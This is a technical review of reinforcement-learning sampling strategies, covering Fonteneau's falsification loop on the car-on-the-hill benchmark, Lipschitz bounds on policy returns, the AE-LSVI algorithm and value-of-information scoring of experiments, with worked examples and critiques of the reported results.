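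Suppose 5% of all state-action pairs are falsifiers. A single prediction might flag 4% of all pairs and be right about half of them, missing falsifiers that make up 3% of all pairs. A set of predictions might flag 24% of all pairs and catch four-fifths of the falsifiers, missing only 1% of all pairs. The set finds more falsifiers, but only one in six of its experiments changes the policy, compared with one in two for the single prediction and one in twenty for uniform sampling. A tester who wants one falsifier quickly should prefer the single prediction, provided it flags something within the trial cap. Misses matter more to a tester who wants to argue that a policy has survived a thorough search.

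The loop runs every predicted falsifier it finds, so the tester can count hits and false alarms directly. Misses appear only when the loop reaches its cap and runs a random experiment. To count them, the tester must also screen the random pair, which requires one more relearning. If 100 experiments predicted to leave the policy unchanged all did so, the tester could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such pairs were misses. This estimate averages over a changing batch and covers only turns in which the loop found no predicted falsifier within its cap. If the learner plans on a Gaussian-process mean, there are no hits or false alarms, and every actual falsifier is a miss.

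### Noisy systems

In a noisy system, the same experiment can change the policy on one run and leave it unchanged on the next. A pair then has only some probability of being a falsifier, and a single run may put it in the wrong cell of the table. If a pair that rarely changes the policy happens to do so on that run, it counts as a hit if the loop selected it and as a miss if the loop rejected it. A pair that usually changes the policy may likewise count as a false alarm if selected, or a correct pass if rejected, because of one run that left the policy unchanged.

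Rewards that are high by chance are a particular problem for a nearest-record learner, because it uses one noisy reward as the value of a whole cell. Suppose action A is known to earn 1, while action B earns 0.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noise is normal, a single trial of B earns more than 1 about 34% of the time, and the learner then switches to the worse action.

Fonteneau and colleagues suggest sampling each state-action pair several times as a first step towards handling noise. Averaging 25 trials of B would reduce the chance of a wrong switch to 2.3%, but a budget of 1,000 experiments would then cover only 40 pairs.

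Repeated trials also require a change to the Voronoi learner, which allows only one record per pair. Averaging the rewards is harmless, but averaging the next states can produce a state the system never reaches from that pair. If a disturbance sends the system to 0 on half the runs and to 1 on the others, the average is 0.5. The learner should keep all the outcomes, compute the reward plus the best future value for each, and average those totals. With 25 outcomes per cell, the backward pass takes about 25 times as long for the same number of cells.

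A Gaussian process handles repeated trials without modification, because the noise variance σ² reduces the weight of each result. If s² is 0.04 and σ² is 0.25, one new result moves the mean at that point by only 14% of the difference between the observed and predicted values. This makes lucky hits rarer, but it also means that overturning a policy that is wrong takes more experiments.

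## The car-on-the-hill experiment

Fonteneau and colleagues tested the loop on one simulated problem, the *car on the hill*, a standard benchmark in reinforcement learning. An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to back up the left slope to gain enough speed to climb the right one. The problem has only two state variables and two actions, so all the records in a batch fit on one plot.

### The task

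The state consists of the car's horizontal position z, between −1 and 1 m, and its velocity ż, between −3 and 3 m/s. The action is a horizontal force u of −4 N (left) or +4 N (right). The height of the ground is

H(z) = z² + z for z < 0, and z/√(1 + 5z²) for z ≥ 0

and the car, a point with a mass of 1 kg, accelerates at

z̈ = [u − gH′(z) − ż²H′(z)H″(z)] / [1 + H′(z)²]

with g = 9.81 m/s². It starts at rest at the bottom of the valley, at z = −0.5. At z = 0 the slope is 1, so gravity opposes the 4 N push with 9.81 N. A steady push to the right takes the car only to about z = −0.09 before it rolls back.

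The horizon is 20 steps of 0.1 s each. If the car passes z = 1 at no more than 3 m/s, it earns +1 on that step and every later one. If it passes z = −1 or exceeds 3 m/s, it earns −1 on that step and every later one. All other steps earn 0.

The return therefore depends on how quickly the car reaches the top or leaves the permitted region. According to the equations above, pushing left for about 0.6 s and then right takes the car over the top after about 1.83 s, during the nineteenth step. That leaves two rewarded steps, for a return of 2. Fonteneau doesn't say whether 2 is the maximum, but it very probably is, because switching direction earlier or later doesn't get the car over the top by the end of the eighteenth step. Forces between the two extremes wouldn't help either. Hofer and Gimbert (2016), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Exploration in Continuous State and Action*,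 note that the optimal strategy for this problem uses only two actions.

A return of 0 takes no skill. Holding either force for all twenty steps keeps the car in the valley and earns 0.

### The protocol

The experiment compares the loop, called falsification sampling here, with uniform sampling, using 50 runs of each. Every run starts with the same two transitions, one for each force, both taken from the starting state. The batch then grows by one transition at a time until it has 1,000. Falsification sampling uses the trial cap of 2n. Both strategies use the Voronoi learner, and the simulator computes the true return of each action sequence the learner outputs.

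The learner also receives four artificial records in which a car that has won or lost stays in that state whichever force is applied. These records help both strategies equally.

Both strategies can also place the car at any position and speed, which makes rewards much easier to find. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel used the same car in 2005 and collected transitions by driving it with random forces from the bottom of the valley. Their 1,000 drives produced 58,090 transitions, of which only 18, or about 0.03%, reached the top. When the state is drawn uniformly, the car is often already close to z = 1 and moving right. Based on the geometry, roughly one draw in thirty should reach the top, about a hundred times the rate for random driving.

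Falsification sampling also starts as uniform sampling. As long as every record has a reward of 0, the learner predicts a return of 0 for every sequence. If it breaks ties in a fixed way, no predicted record can change its output, so the loop runs random experiments until one yields a non-zero reward.

### Returns after 1,000 transitions

Fonteneau gives the following distribution of returns for the policies learned from the final batches. The means are calculated from the percentages.

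| Return | Falsification sampling | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 0% |
| 0 | 62% | 38% |
| −1 | 2% | 8% |
| −2 | 2% | 30% |
| −3 | 0% | 12% |
| −4 | 0% | 8% |
| −5 | 0% | 2% |
| −6 | 0% | 2% |
| Mean | 0.56 | −1.58 |

Falsification sampling got the car over the top in 17 of 50 runs, while uniform sampling never did. If the two strategies were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a million. The size of the advantage is less certain. Falsification sampling achieved a return of 2 in 14 of 50 runs, so the true chance of that return could plausibly be between 18% and 42%.

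In 31 of the 50 uniform runs, the learned policy drove the car out of bounds and did worse than holding one force throughout. The spacing of the records helps explain this. With about 500 records for each force, the average Voronoi cell measures roughly 0.15 m by 0.15 m/s. A car moving at 1.5 m/s covers 0.15 m in one step, so copying the nearest record can give an error as large as the movement itself. Over 20 steps, such errors can send the car out of bounds when the plan was to climb the hill.

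Uniform sampling needed 10,000 transitions for similar results, which would shrink the average cell to about 0.05 m by 0.05 m/s. Fonteneau gives the 10,000 figure in a single sentence, without a distribution of returns or a number of runs, so it is only a rough estimate.

Some falsification runs produced a policy with a return of 2 from fewer than 200 transitions, while no uniform run did so at any size up to 1,000. Uniform sampling needs an estimated 10,000 transitions to match the whole set of falsification results at 1,000, so the falsification loop needs a tenth as much data. Comparing 200 with 10,000 to claim a fiftyfold reduction would be misleading, because 200 describes only the fastest runs.

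The loop can also lose a good policy after finding it, because it keeps searching for experiments that would change its current policy. Fonteneau plots the distribution of returns at each batch size but doesn't follow individual runs, so the plots don't show how many of the 31 runs that ended at 0 had a better policy earlier.

### Where the chosen experiments lay

Fonteneau plots the 1,000 records from the first run of each strategy, along with the path the car takes under the final policy. The falsification records tend to lie near high-performing trajectories, while the uniform records cover the whole state space. This is a visual impression from one run of each strategy, with no measure of how concentrated the records are.

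The pattern fits how the loop selects experiments, since small changes in a predicted outcome matter most near routes that already look good. Extra records there also make the learner's predictions more accurate along the route the car will probably take.

It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from testing for a change of policy. A simpler strategy could take the states on the candidate policy's predicted path, shift each one slightly at random, and run experiments there. This would put many records in the same region without relearning the policy for every candidate experiment. Fonteneau and colleagues didn't include such a baseline. Comparing the loop with it would have helped show whether the benefit comes mainly from sampling near the path or whether the falsification test also contributes.

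### Other limits of the comparison

The authors call the results "promising", which seems fair for a single deterministic problem with two state variables. The experiment provides no evidence about noisy systems or about high-dimensional problems, where a random draw is much less likely to land near a useful path.

Nearly two-thirds of the falsification runs still ended with a score of 0. The fastest climb takes 19 of the 20 steps, so a policy that reaches the top a tenth of a second too late scores the same as one that never leaves the valley. A longer horizon would separate these policies and show whether the loop usually came close.

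The comparison gives both strategies the same number of real transitions but not the same computing time, since only falsification sampling screens its candidates.

The choice of learner matters too. Ernst and colleagues compared several on this car, using records from random driving. They scored each policy by its discounted return, averaged over many starting states. An optimal policy scored 0.36. With records from 1,000 drives, the best nearest-neighbour learner scored 0.23, and one that averaged 50 randomised decision trees scored 0.29. With 100 drives, the scores were 0.02 and 0.12. These learners output feedback policies, so their scores don't translate directly into returns for the Voronoi learner's fixed sequences. But they suggest that a better learner could achieve higher returns with uniformly drawn records, which might make the tenfold saving smaller.

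Finally, the experiment measures how good the learned policies are, not how quickly the loop exposes a bad one. Fonteneau doesn't report how many predicted falsifiers the loop ran, how many of them changed the policy, or how often the loop reached the trial cap and ran a random experiment, so the hit rate of the predictions is unknown.

### How few records can be enough

In *Optimal Sample Selection for Batch-Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Rachelson, Schnitzler and colleagues ran a separate experiment on the same car to look for the smallest useful batch. They searched for sets of 20 transitions from which a learner could compute a good policy. Wehenkel and Ernst, of the Liège group, co-wrote both this paper and the falsification paper.

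The search starts with a probability distribution over sets of 20 state-action pairs. In each round it draws 500 sets, gets the real outcomes from the simulator, and learns a policy from each set. It scores every policy by driving the simulated car from seven starting positions, keeps the best 50 sets, and fits a new distribution to them. Over 40 rounds, the sets concentrate on the states most useful for learning the policy.

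The search found sets of 20 transitions that gave near-optimal policies, and the authors report similar results with even smaller sets. Fonteneau and colleagues later wrote that the method had found an optimal policy from fewer than 20 transitions, but had to generate hundreds of thousands to do so. That estimate is consistent with the search settings, since 40 rounds of 500 sets of 20 transitions make 400,000. Scoring the policies also took up to 140,000 simulated drives.

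The search identified the good sets only after testing the policies they produced on the real system, so a tester with a budget of 1,000 experiments couldn't find them this way. The 20 records also work partly as adjustable settings for the policy. The search changes them until the learner happens to output a good policy, so they may not be enough to describe the car's dynamics accurately.

The number can't be a strict target for the falsification loop either, because Rachelson and colleagues used a tree-based learner that produces a feedback policy and discounted later rewards by 5% per step. Still, their result shows that the car problem doesn't inherently require 1,000 records. The loop uses much of its budget to identify which records are useful.

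### Replication and open questions

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the falsification experiment. The 2013 journal article by Fonteneau and colleagues presents the same 50 runs and the same percentages, so it is not a second test.

Few researchers have taken up the method. In December 2025 the University of Liège's repository listed two Scopus citations for the falsification paper, one of them a self-citation. The sample-selection paper by Rachelson and colleagues had eight, including two self-citations. These low counts mean that few people have had occasion to find a mistake in the falsification result or to try the method on a harder problem, though they don't show that the result is wrong.

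Repeating the experiment should be easy, since the thesis gives the equations, the learner and the trial cap. However, the thesis omits some details, including how the learner chooses between equally good actions and how it weighs a difference in position against a difference in speed. Either could change which experiments the loop selects, so a careful replication would have to try several versions.

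The authors still want to know when a change of policy is a real improvement. They also ask how errors in the predictive model affect the predicted changes, and in particular how often they lead to experiments that leave the policy unchanged. Other open questions are under what assumptions, and how fast, the batches would converge to ones from which the learner can compute an optimal or near-optimal policy, and how to adapt the method to random disturbances and to actions that vary continuously, such as any force between −4 and 4 N.

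## Ruling out policies with bounds on their return

A change of policy doesn't prove that the old policy was worse, so the group's other sampling strategy uses bounds on the return to prove that one action sequence is worse than another. For each sequence, it computes a range that must contain the return, and it discards the sequence if the whole range lies below that of another. *Generating Informative Trajectories by using Bounds on the Return of Control Policies* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) sets out the idea in two pages and leaves the theory and experiments for later. The group's 2013 article contains a first test.

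### Bounds from chains of records

If a batch contains a complete run of an action sequence from x0, the tester can add up the rewards to get the sequence's return. Usually the batch holds only scattered transitions, and the tester has to piece a run together. For each step t, the tester picks a record l_t whose action is u_t, the sequence's action at that step. The resulting run is broken, because each record starts in a slightly different state from the one where the previous record ended. The Lipschitz constants L_f and L_ρ bound the error that each gap can add to the return computed from this run.

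Let V_N(x) be the total reward from the last N actions of the sequence if they start in state x, and suppose the starting state shifts by a distance d. With one action left, the reward changes by at most L_ρ d. With N + 1 actions left, the first reward changes by at most L_ρ d and the next state by at most L_f d, which then affects the remaining N rewards. If L_N limits how fast V_N can change, it follows that

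L_{N+1} = L_ρ + L_f L_N, and so L_N = L_ρ (1 + L_f + … + L_f^{N−1})

The return of the sequence is V_T(x0). Moving the start from x0 to the state x^{l_0} of the first record lowers this value by at most L_T times the distance between them. From x^{l_0}, the record shows exactly what happens: the system earns r^{l_0} and moves to y^{l_0}, with T − 1 actions left. The tester then moves from y^{l_0} to the state of the next record at a cost of at most L_{T−1} times that distance, and continues to the end. This gives the lower bound

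J ≥ Σ [ r^{l_t} − L_{T−t} ‖y^{l_{t−1}} − x^{l_t}‖ ]

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1 and y^{l_{−1}} stands for x0. Adding the penalties instead of subtracting them gives an upper bound.

Any chain with the right actions gives valid bounds, and a record can appear in a chain more than once. The tester wants the chain with the highest lower bound and the chain with the lowest upper bound, which may be different. Fonteneau finds them by dynamic programming, in time proportional to the horizon and to the square of the number of records. Adding records never loosens the best bounds, because every old chain remains available.

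Fonteneau also proves that each bound lies within Cα of the true return, where α is again the largest distance from any state-action pair to the nearest record with the same action, and

C = T L_ρ + (1 + L_f)(L_1 + … + L_T)

This guarantee requires records everywhere, but the bounds themselves may not. Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues (2012) point out in *Min Max Generalization for Two-stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* that the bounds for a given starting state depend on how many records lie near the paths the system actually takes from there. So a few well-placed experiments can be enough.

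### Possibly optimal policies and the next experiment

An action sequence is *possibly optimal* if its upper bound is at least as high as every other sequence's lower bound. If its upper bound is below another sequence's lower bound, the other sequence must have a higher return, which proves the first suboptimal without running either one. As long as the constants are valid, the test never discards an optimal sequence, because an optimal sequence's upper bound is at least the best return and no lower bound can exceed that.

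A candidate policy that stays in the set has not gained any support. At the start, the set usually contains every sequence, good or bad.

To choose the next experiment, Fonteneau and colleagues use a *min-max rule*. For each state-action pair, the tester considers every outcome compatible with the records and the Lipschitz constants. The tester adds each outcome to a copy of the batch, recomputes all the bounds, drops the sequences that are no longer possibly optimal, and notes the widest remaining range between an upper and a lower bound. The score of the pair is the widest range under the worst outcome, and the tester runs the experiment with the lowest score:

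choose (x, u) to minimise the maximum, over compatible (r, y) and possibly optimal sequences, of (upper bound − lower bound)

Unlike the falsification loop, this rule needs neither a batch learner nor a single best guess about the outcome.

### The toy problem by hand

In the 2013 article, Fonteneau and colleagues test the rule on a system with one state variable, where f(x, u) = ρ(x, u) = x + u. The system starts at x0 = −0.65. With five actions (−0.2, −0.1, 0, +0.1 and +0.2) and a horizon of three steps, there are 125 possible action sequences. The best sequence takes +0.2 three times, moving the state to −0.45, −0.25 and then −0.05, and returns −0.45 − 0.25 − 0.05 = −0.75.

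The tester knows only that L_f = L_ρ = 1, so the multipliers for the gaps are L_3 = 3, L_2 = 2 and L_1 = 1. The tester has one record for each action, all taken at x = 0, so the only available chain for the best sequence uses the record of +0.2 three times.

| Step | Gap | Multiplier | Penalty | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | from −0.65 to 0 | 3 | 1.95 | 0.2 |
| 1 | from 0.2 to 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
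| 2 | from 0.2 to 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.55 | 0.6 |

The return must therefore lie between 0.6 − 2.55 = −1.95 and 0.6 + 2.55 = 3.15. The other sequences have similarly wide ranges. Across all 125 sequences, the highest lower bound is −1.75 and the lowest upper bound is 1.75, so the batch rules out none of them.

Suppose the tester now tries +0.2 at −0.65. The reward and the next state are both −0.45. For the lower bound, the best chain starts with this new record, which leaves no gap at x0, and then uses the old record twice:

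−0.45 + (0.2 − 2 × 0.45) + (0.2 − 0.2) = −1.15

For the upper bound, the best chain uses the new record three times:

−0.45 + (−0.45 + 2 × 0.2) + (−0.45 + 0.2) = −0.75

One experiment has cut the width of the range from 5.10 to 0.40, and the upper bound now equals the true return. The bounds still don't rule out any sequence, because the highest lower bound is −1.15 and every sequence has an upper bound of at least −0.75.

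Next, the tester tries −0.2 at −0.65 and observes −0.85 for both the reward and the next state. Using this record three times gives an upper bound for the sequence (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2):

−0.85 + (−0.85 + 2 × 0.2) + (−0.85 + 0.2) = −1.95

This upper bound is below −1.15, so the best sequence certainly earns more. The true return of (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2) is −3.15, so the bound is loose, but it is tight enough to rule the sequence out. The same experiment also rules out the three sequences that contain −0.2 twice and +0.2 once, whose upper bounds are −1.55. That leaves 121 sequences.

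The min-max rule could have led to both of these experiments, but it doesn't favor the one with +0.2. At the start, the ranges for (+0.2, +0.2, +0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2) are tied for the widest, at 5.10. A single experiment tries one action, so it leaves at least one of these ranges unchanged. Every possible experiment therefore scores 5.10, and the choice has to be random. Once the tester has tried +0.2 at x0, trying −0.2 there lowers the score to 4.70, the best value available. The score depends only on the widest range, so narrowing the range for any other sequence doesn't improve it.

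Ruling out the remaining sequences takes much tighter bounds. The runner-up, (+0.2, +0.2, +0.1), returns −0.85, only 0.1 less than the best sequence.

### Forty transitions against eighty

Fonteneau and colleagues started from the same five records and compared the min-max rule with uniform sampling over 50 runs. They approximated the rule by trying a random set of experiments and outcomes and keeping the best. On average, 40 transitions chosen this way narrowed down the set of possibly optimal sequences as much as 80 sampled uniformly. This is a comparison of the average number of sequences left, so it doesn't mean that 40 transitions were enough to isolate the best one.

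The article says that trying every sequence would take 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 transitions, one for each way of starting or continuing a sequence. But many sequences pass through the same states. For example, +0.1 followed by −0.1 leads to the same state as 0 followed by 0. Over the three decisions the system can be in only nine different states, so 9 × 5 = 45 transitions are enough to calculate all 125 returns exactly. A tester could find these states by trying every action at x0 and then at each new state reached. The min-max rule's 40 transitions are therefore a smaller saving on this problem than the figure of 155 suggests.

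The set of possibly optimal policies is conjectured to shrink to exactly the optimal ones after finitely many experiments. The conjecture is based on the convergence of the bounds, and its proof has been left to future work. For uniform sampling on a bounded state space, the result follows from Fonteneau's theorem. If the best non-optimal sequence falls short of the optimum by ε, the bounds separate them once 2Cα is less than ε, and uniform sampling eventually makes α that small. This argument doesn't apply to the min-max rule, which might leave parts of the space without records.

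The theorem also requires far more data than the toy problem needs. In that problem, C = 15 and ε = 0.1, so α must be below 1/300. Spreading records that densely over the states where the system makes decisions would take about 600 transitions.

### When the bounds are too loose

The penalties depend on constants that the tester has to know in advance. If the constants are too small, the tester can discard an optimal policy. If they are too large, the bounds are valid but may never let the tester discard anything.

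A navigation problem in Fonteneau's thesis shows how large the second problem can be. A robot on a plane has 25 moves in which to reach an area of high reward, and a puddle with very negative rewards lies in the way. The batch holds 164,836 transitions on a regular grid, and the thesis sets L_f = 1 and L_ρ at about 1.37 million. The robot starts halfway between grid points, 0.017 from the nearest records. This gap alone costs

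25 × 1.37 million × 0.0174 ≈ 598,000

The reward formula limits the return of any run to between about −22,500 and about 800. Every lower bound is therefore below −597,000, while no upper bound can be below −22,500, so the batch cannot rule out any sequence. Fonteneau calls the lower bound "rather conservative". The steepest slopes of the three terms in the reward add up to about 17,500, so the constant was nearly 80 times larger than necessary. But even with the smaller constant, the first gap would subtract about 7,600 from the lower bound, much more than the highest possible return.

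Bounds that are far too loose to refute a policy can still rank policies sensibly, because they penalise routes with few records nearby. On this problem, Fonteneau's cautious learner, which outputs the action sequence with the highest lower bound, steered the robot around the puddle. It did so even after he removed the records of the puddle from the batch, whereas a tree-based learner then drove the robot straight through.

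Long horizons make the penalties larger. If L_f is 1, the multiplier for the first gap grows in proportion to T. If L_f exceeds 1, it grows exponentially:

L_T = L_ρ (L_f^T − 1) / (L_f − 1)

With L_ρ = 1 and twenty steps, the multiplier is 20 when L_f is 1 and about 6,650 when L_f is 1.5. A gap of 0.01 therefore loosens the bound by 0.2 units of reward in the first case and about 66 in the second. If L_f is 0.5, the multiplier never exceeds 2, so the method suits systems in which nearby states move closer together over time.

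Some of the looseness comes from the chains rather than from a lack of data. The tightest possible lower bound is the worst return among all systems that fit the records and the constants. Fonteneau and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard even for two steps, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as the batch grows. They therefore offer two approximations for the two-step case. A chain must use the same record to bound the first reward and predict the next state. The simpler approximation can use a different record for each, and the other weighs all the records together. Both give valid bounds that are never looser than those from chains, so a tester could rule out at least as many policies with the same data.

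Choosing the experiment also takes a lot of computation. If the random search tries 100 experiments with 100 outcomes each, it has to compute two bounds for each of 125 sequences 10,000 times, or 2.5 million bounds to choose one real transition. With two actions and twenty steps, there are about a million sequences and 21 billion bounds. In his thesis, Fonteneau says that computational complexity is a drawback of the approach, and he presents the falsification loop as a strategy that also doesn't require Lipschitz continuity.

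The loop has that advantage on its own test problem, car-on-the-hill, where the reward jumps from 0 to 1 when the car passes the top, so no finite L_ρ exists and the bounds don't apply. The 2013 article tests the two strategies on different problems, so it doesn't show which needs fewer experiments on problems where both apply.

### Confidence bounds for noisy systems

The chain argument fails when a system has random disturbances, because a record no longer shows what its action always does. A single reward that was high by chance could raise the lower bound of every sequence that uses it. A tester can instead use *confidence bounds*, which hold with a stated probability. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm, AE-LSVI, based on such bounds. Like the Liège strategies, it assumes that the tester can start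 the system in any state.

AE-LSVI bounds the value of individual actions, not of whole sequences. The value of an action in a given state and at a given time step is its reward plus the most the system can be expected to earn afterwards. The algorithm estimates these values from the last step backwards, using a regression whose predictions have the same form as the mean of a Gaussian process. It does this twice:

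- The optimistic estimate assumes the highest plausible value for each recorded next state, and then adds b times the model's uncertainty.
- The pessimistic estimate assumes the lowest plausible value for each next state, and then subtracts b times the uncertainty.

For each time step, AE-LSVI picks the state with the largest difference between the highest upper bound of any action and the highest lower bound of any action. It then tries the action with the highest upper bound in that state. Each round therefore yields one transition per time step.

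Suppose that in one state the value of action A lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and that of B between 0.5 and 0.6. The difference between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. In a second state, A lies between 0.7 and 0.8 and B between 0 and 0.6, so the difference is only 0.1. AE-LSVI therefore tries A in the first state, where the best action is still in doubt. A tester who chose the widest range would try B in the second state, which would be wasteful because B can't be the best action where A is worth at least 0.7. AE-LSVI never tries an action that its current bounds have ruled out, because it always picks the one with the highest upper bound.

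The final policy takes the action with the highest lower bound found in any round. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the horizon is T and the algorithm runs for m rounds, then with high probability the policy's expected return from any starting state falls short of the optimum by at most

2√3 · b · T(T + 1) · √(Γ/m)

Γ measures how much m observations could reveal about a function with the chosen kernel. For most common kernels, Γ grows more slowly than m.

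The guarantee requires the tester to choose a kernel that suits the system and to know a bound on the complexity of the value functions. This bound replaces the Lipschitz constants. The guarantee also requires a very large number of transitions. For a linear model with d features, T steps and a tolerated shortfall of ε, that number grows as d³T⁷/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. When T = 20, T⁷ is 1.28 billion.

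Li and colleagues tested AE-LSVI with a budget of 1,000 transitions on a pole-balancing task, a navigation task and two simulated plasma-control tasks. They started the final policies from a different part of the state space than usual. The table gives average returns over five runs. The last column shows the best result from any of four methods that had to explore by running whole episodes.

| Task | AE-LSVI | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs | Best episode-based method |
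|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16.8 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
| Navigation | 22.3 | 15.3 | 17.5 | 21.4 |
| Plasma, β tracking | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Plasma, β + rotation | 14.3 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

AE-LSVI beat random sampling on all four tasks, although on the last task the standard error of the random result was 1.4, about as large as the difference. It did little or no better than the best episode-based method. From the usual starting states, some episode-based methods did clearly better than AE-LSVI, with returns of up to 19.3 on Cartpole compared with 15.2. If a policy will always start from the same place, experiments spread over the whole state space are partly wasted. The Liège bounds avoid this because they concern only the return from x0.

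These experiments also don't test the guarantee. The theorem requires b to be at least 4.7 times the horizon, whereas the experiments use 0.5 by default. The narrower bounds may help the algorithm choose useful experiments, but a tester could not use them to conclude, at the stated confidence, that an action is suboptimal.

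## Scoring an experiment by what it would change

The falsification loop runs the first experiment whose predicted outcome would change the policy. It ignores how much the policy would improve and how likely the revision is. Other methods score every candidate experiment and run the one with the highest score. Different scoring methods can rank the same experiments in opposite orders.

Suppose a one-step problem has three actions, and a single trial reveals what an action is worth. The tester already knows that A is worth 1. B is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. C is worth either 1.1 or 0.8, with equal probability. On average B is worth 0.5 and C is worth 0.95, so the candidate policy chooses A. A loop that predicts the average outcome tests neither B nor C, because both predictions are below A's value of 1.

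The tester could instead rank experiments by their chance of changing the policy. That puts C first at 50%, ahead of B at 10%. But a successful trial of C raises the return by only 0.1, compared with 4 for B.

### How wrong the model would have to be

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong (2008) start from an expert's model of the system, which gives a probability for every possible next state and a reward for every state-action pair. Some of these numbers affect the best policy much more than others. For a surveillance helicopter, it makes little difference whether flying close to the ground ends in a crash 90% or 95% of the time, since the best policy avoids it either way. But the chance of getting a good photograph from a particular angle can determine where the helicopter should fly.

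Their score is the smallest error in one pair's probabilities that would make another policy better:

radius(s, a) = min ‖T − T0‖ over all T for which the candidate policy is no longer optimal

Here T0 is the expert's distribution over next states for the pair (s, a), and everything else in the model stays fixed. The tester tries the pairs with the smallest radius first. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, while the safe route is worth 4. If the expert thinks the shortcut works 70% of the time, the policy takes it. The shortcut remains the better choice unless its true probability of working is below 40%, so the radius is 0.3. If the expert's estimate were 45%, the radius would be 0.05 and the shortcut would be one of the first things to test.

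When an action has many possible next states, the radius is hard to compute exactly. Epshteyn and colleagues estimate it with a version of Newton's method. They start from a distribution in which one next state is certain and find the best policy for it. They then approximate the returns of that policy and the candidate linearly, and move to the nearest distribution where the two approximations are equal. They repeat this until the candidate is the best policy for the new distribution. Their proof that this works covers only systems that can never return to an earlier state, and none of their test problems was of that kind. They report that the estimates were very close to the true values when an action had few possible next states.

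An unknown quantity can have a large effect on the return and none on the policy. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates this with a chain of states that offers a choice only at the last one. Every route collects the earlier rewards, so measuring them can't change the policy. If the choice comes at the first state, all the later rewards affect that choice and are worth measuring.

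Epshteyn and colleagues tested the ranking on six simulated problems, the largest with 5,832 states. For each problem, they randomly altered all the transition probabilities to create 100 "real" systems, then let the tester correct the expert's model one pair at a time. Testing pairs in order of sensitivity gave better policies than testing them in random order on all six problems, and also on the three problems where they altered the rewards instead. However, each test of a pair used 10,000 samples, so correcting 100 pairs took a million transitions. The results show which pairs to measure first if the tester can measure each one almost exactly, but give little evidence about what to do with a budget of 1,000 single transitions.

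In a larger sailing problem, the unknown was the current in ten rings of a whirlpool. The ranking helped when there was a current in either direction. When there was no current, which had an 80% probability under the expert's model, the ranking did about as well as random order.

The radius doesn't depend on how sure the expert is of each number. In the three-action example, the policy changes if C's expected reward rises by 0.05, if A's falls by 0.05, or if B's rises by 0.5. A tester who followed the ranking would try A and C before B, even though they already know A's expected reward.

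Scherrer and Mannor (2004), in *Error reducing sampling in reinforcement learning*, do take account of how much the tester knows about each pair. They derive an upper limit on the error in the estimated returns and calculate how far one more record would lower it. The main part of their score is

c × I(s) × (1/√n − 1/√(n + 1))

where n is the number of records of the pair, I(s) measures how often the system visits state s, and c is the same for all pairs. The full score adds two such terms, one for the current best policy and one for a policy chosen to accumulate as much error as possible. For a state with I(s) = 10 and 100 records of the action, the expression is about 0.005c. For a state with I(s) = 1 and only four records, it is about 0.053c. The rarely visited state is therefore the better place to experiment.

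Scherrer and Mannor compared this with random sampling and with always choosing the least-tried option. They used small random grids and a 40-state problem about when to replace a car, each with and without a free choice of state. It brought the estimated returns close to the true ones faster in all four comparisons, but produced a clearly better policy in only three. They point out that the policy's return changes only when a new record changes the policy, so it moves in jumps. More accurate estimates may therefore bring no improvement for a long time.

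The error limit is useful for ranking experiments but far too loose to certify a policy. On the grids, 30,000 samples spread evenly would give 300 per pair. At 95% confidence, the formula then allows a single step of the calculation to be off by about 343 times the largest possible reward. With the grids' discount factor of 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward in total.

### What the information is worth

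Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, which first appeared in 1999, measure an experiment by how much the tester can expect to gain from it. Let q be the true worth of an action, including the rewards that follow it. Learning q exactly brings a gain only if it changes the choice of action:

- For an action other than the current best, the gain is q − E[q₁] if this is positive, and otherwise 0.
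- For the current best action, the gain is E[q₂] − q if this is positive, and otherwise 0.

E[q₁] and E[q₂] are the expected worths of the best and second-best actions. The *value of perfect information*, or VPI, is the average gain over all the values q might have. In the example,

VPI(B) = 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4

VPI(C) = 0.5 × (1.1 − 1) = 0.05

and VPI(A) is 0, because the tester has nothing left to learn about A. B now comes first by a factor of eight.

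Dearden and colleagues were designing a system that earns rewards while it learns, so their rule also counts the reward it expects to lose by trying an action. It chooses the action with the highest sum of expected worth and VPI. The sum is 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C, so the system wouldn't try B, because the expected loss of 0.5 from choosing B over A outweighs the 0.4 gained from the information. A tester whose experiments don't count toward the return can ignore that loss and rank actions by VPI alone.

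If trials cost money, VPI also helps to decide when to stop running them. Schulze and Evans give the example of a medical trial in which each additional patient costs £5,000 to evaluate. The gain recurs with each use of the policy, so with 100 future uses a trial of B is worth 40 in the example's units and would not be worth running at a price of 50. Schulze and Evans also test a simpler rule from earlier work that compares the price with the largest possible gain, here 100 × 4 = 400. If one trial is enough to reveal B's worth, the trial would be worth running at 50 under that rule.

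In a multi-step problem, the tester needs a probability distribution over q for each state-action pair. Dearden and colleagues get it by drawing a set of complete models that fit the records, solving each one, and averaging the gains. The same set of solved models can score every pair, whereas the falsification loop has to rerun the learner for each draw.

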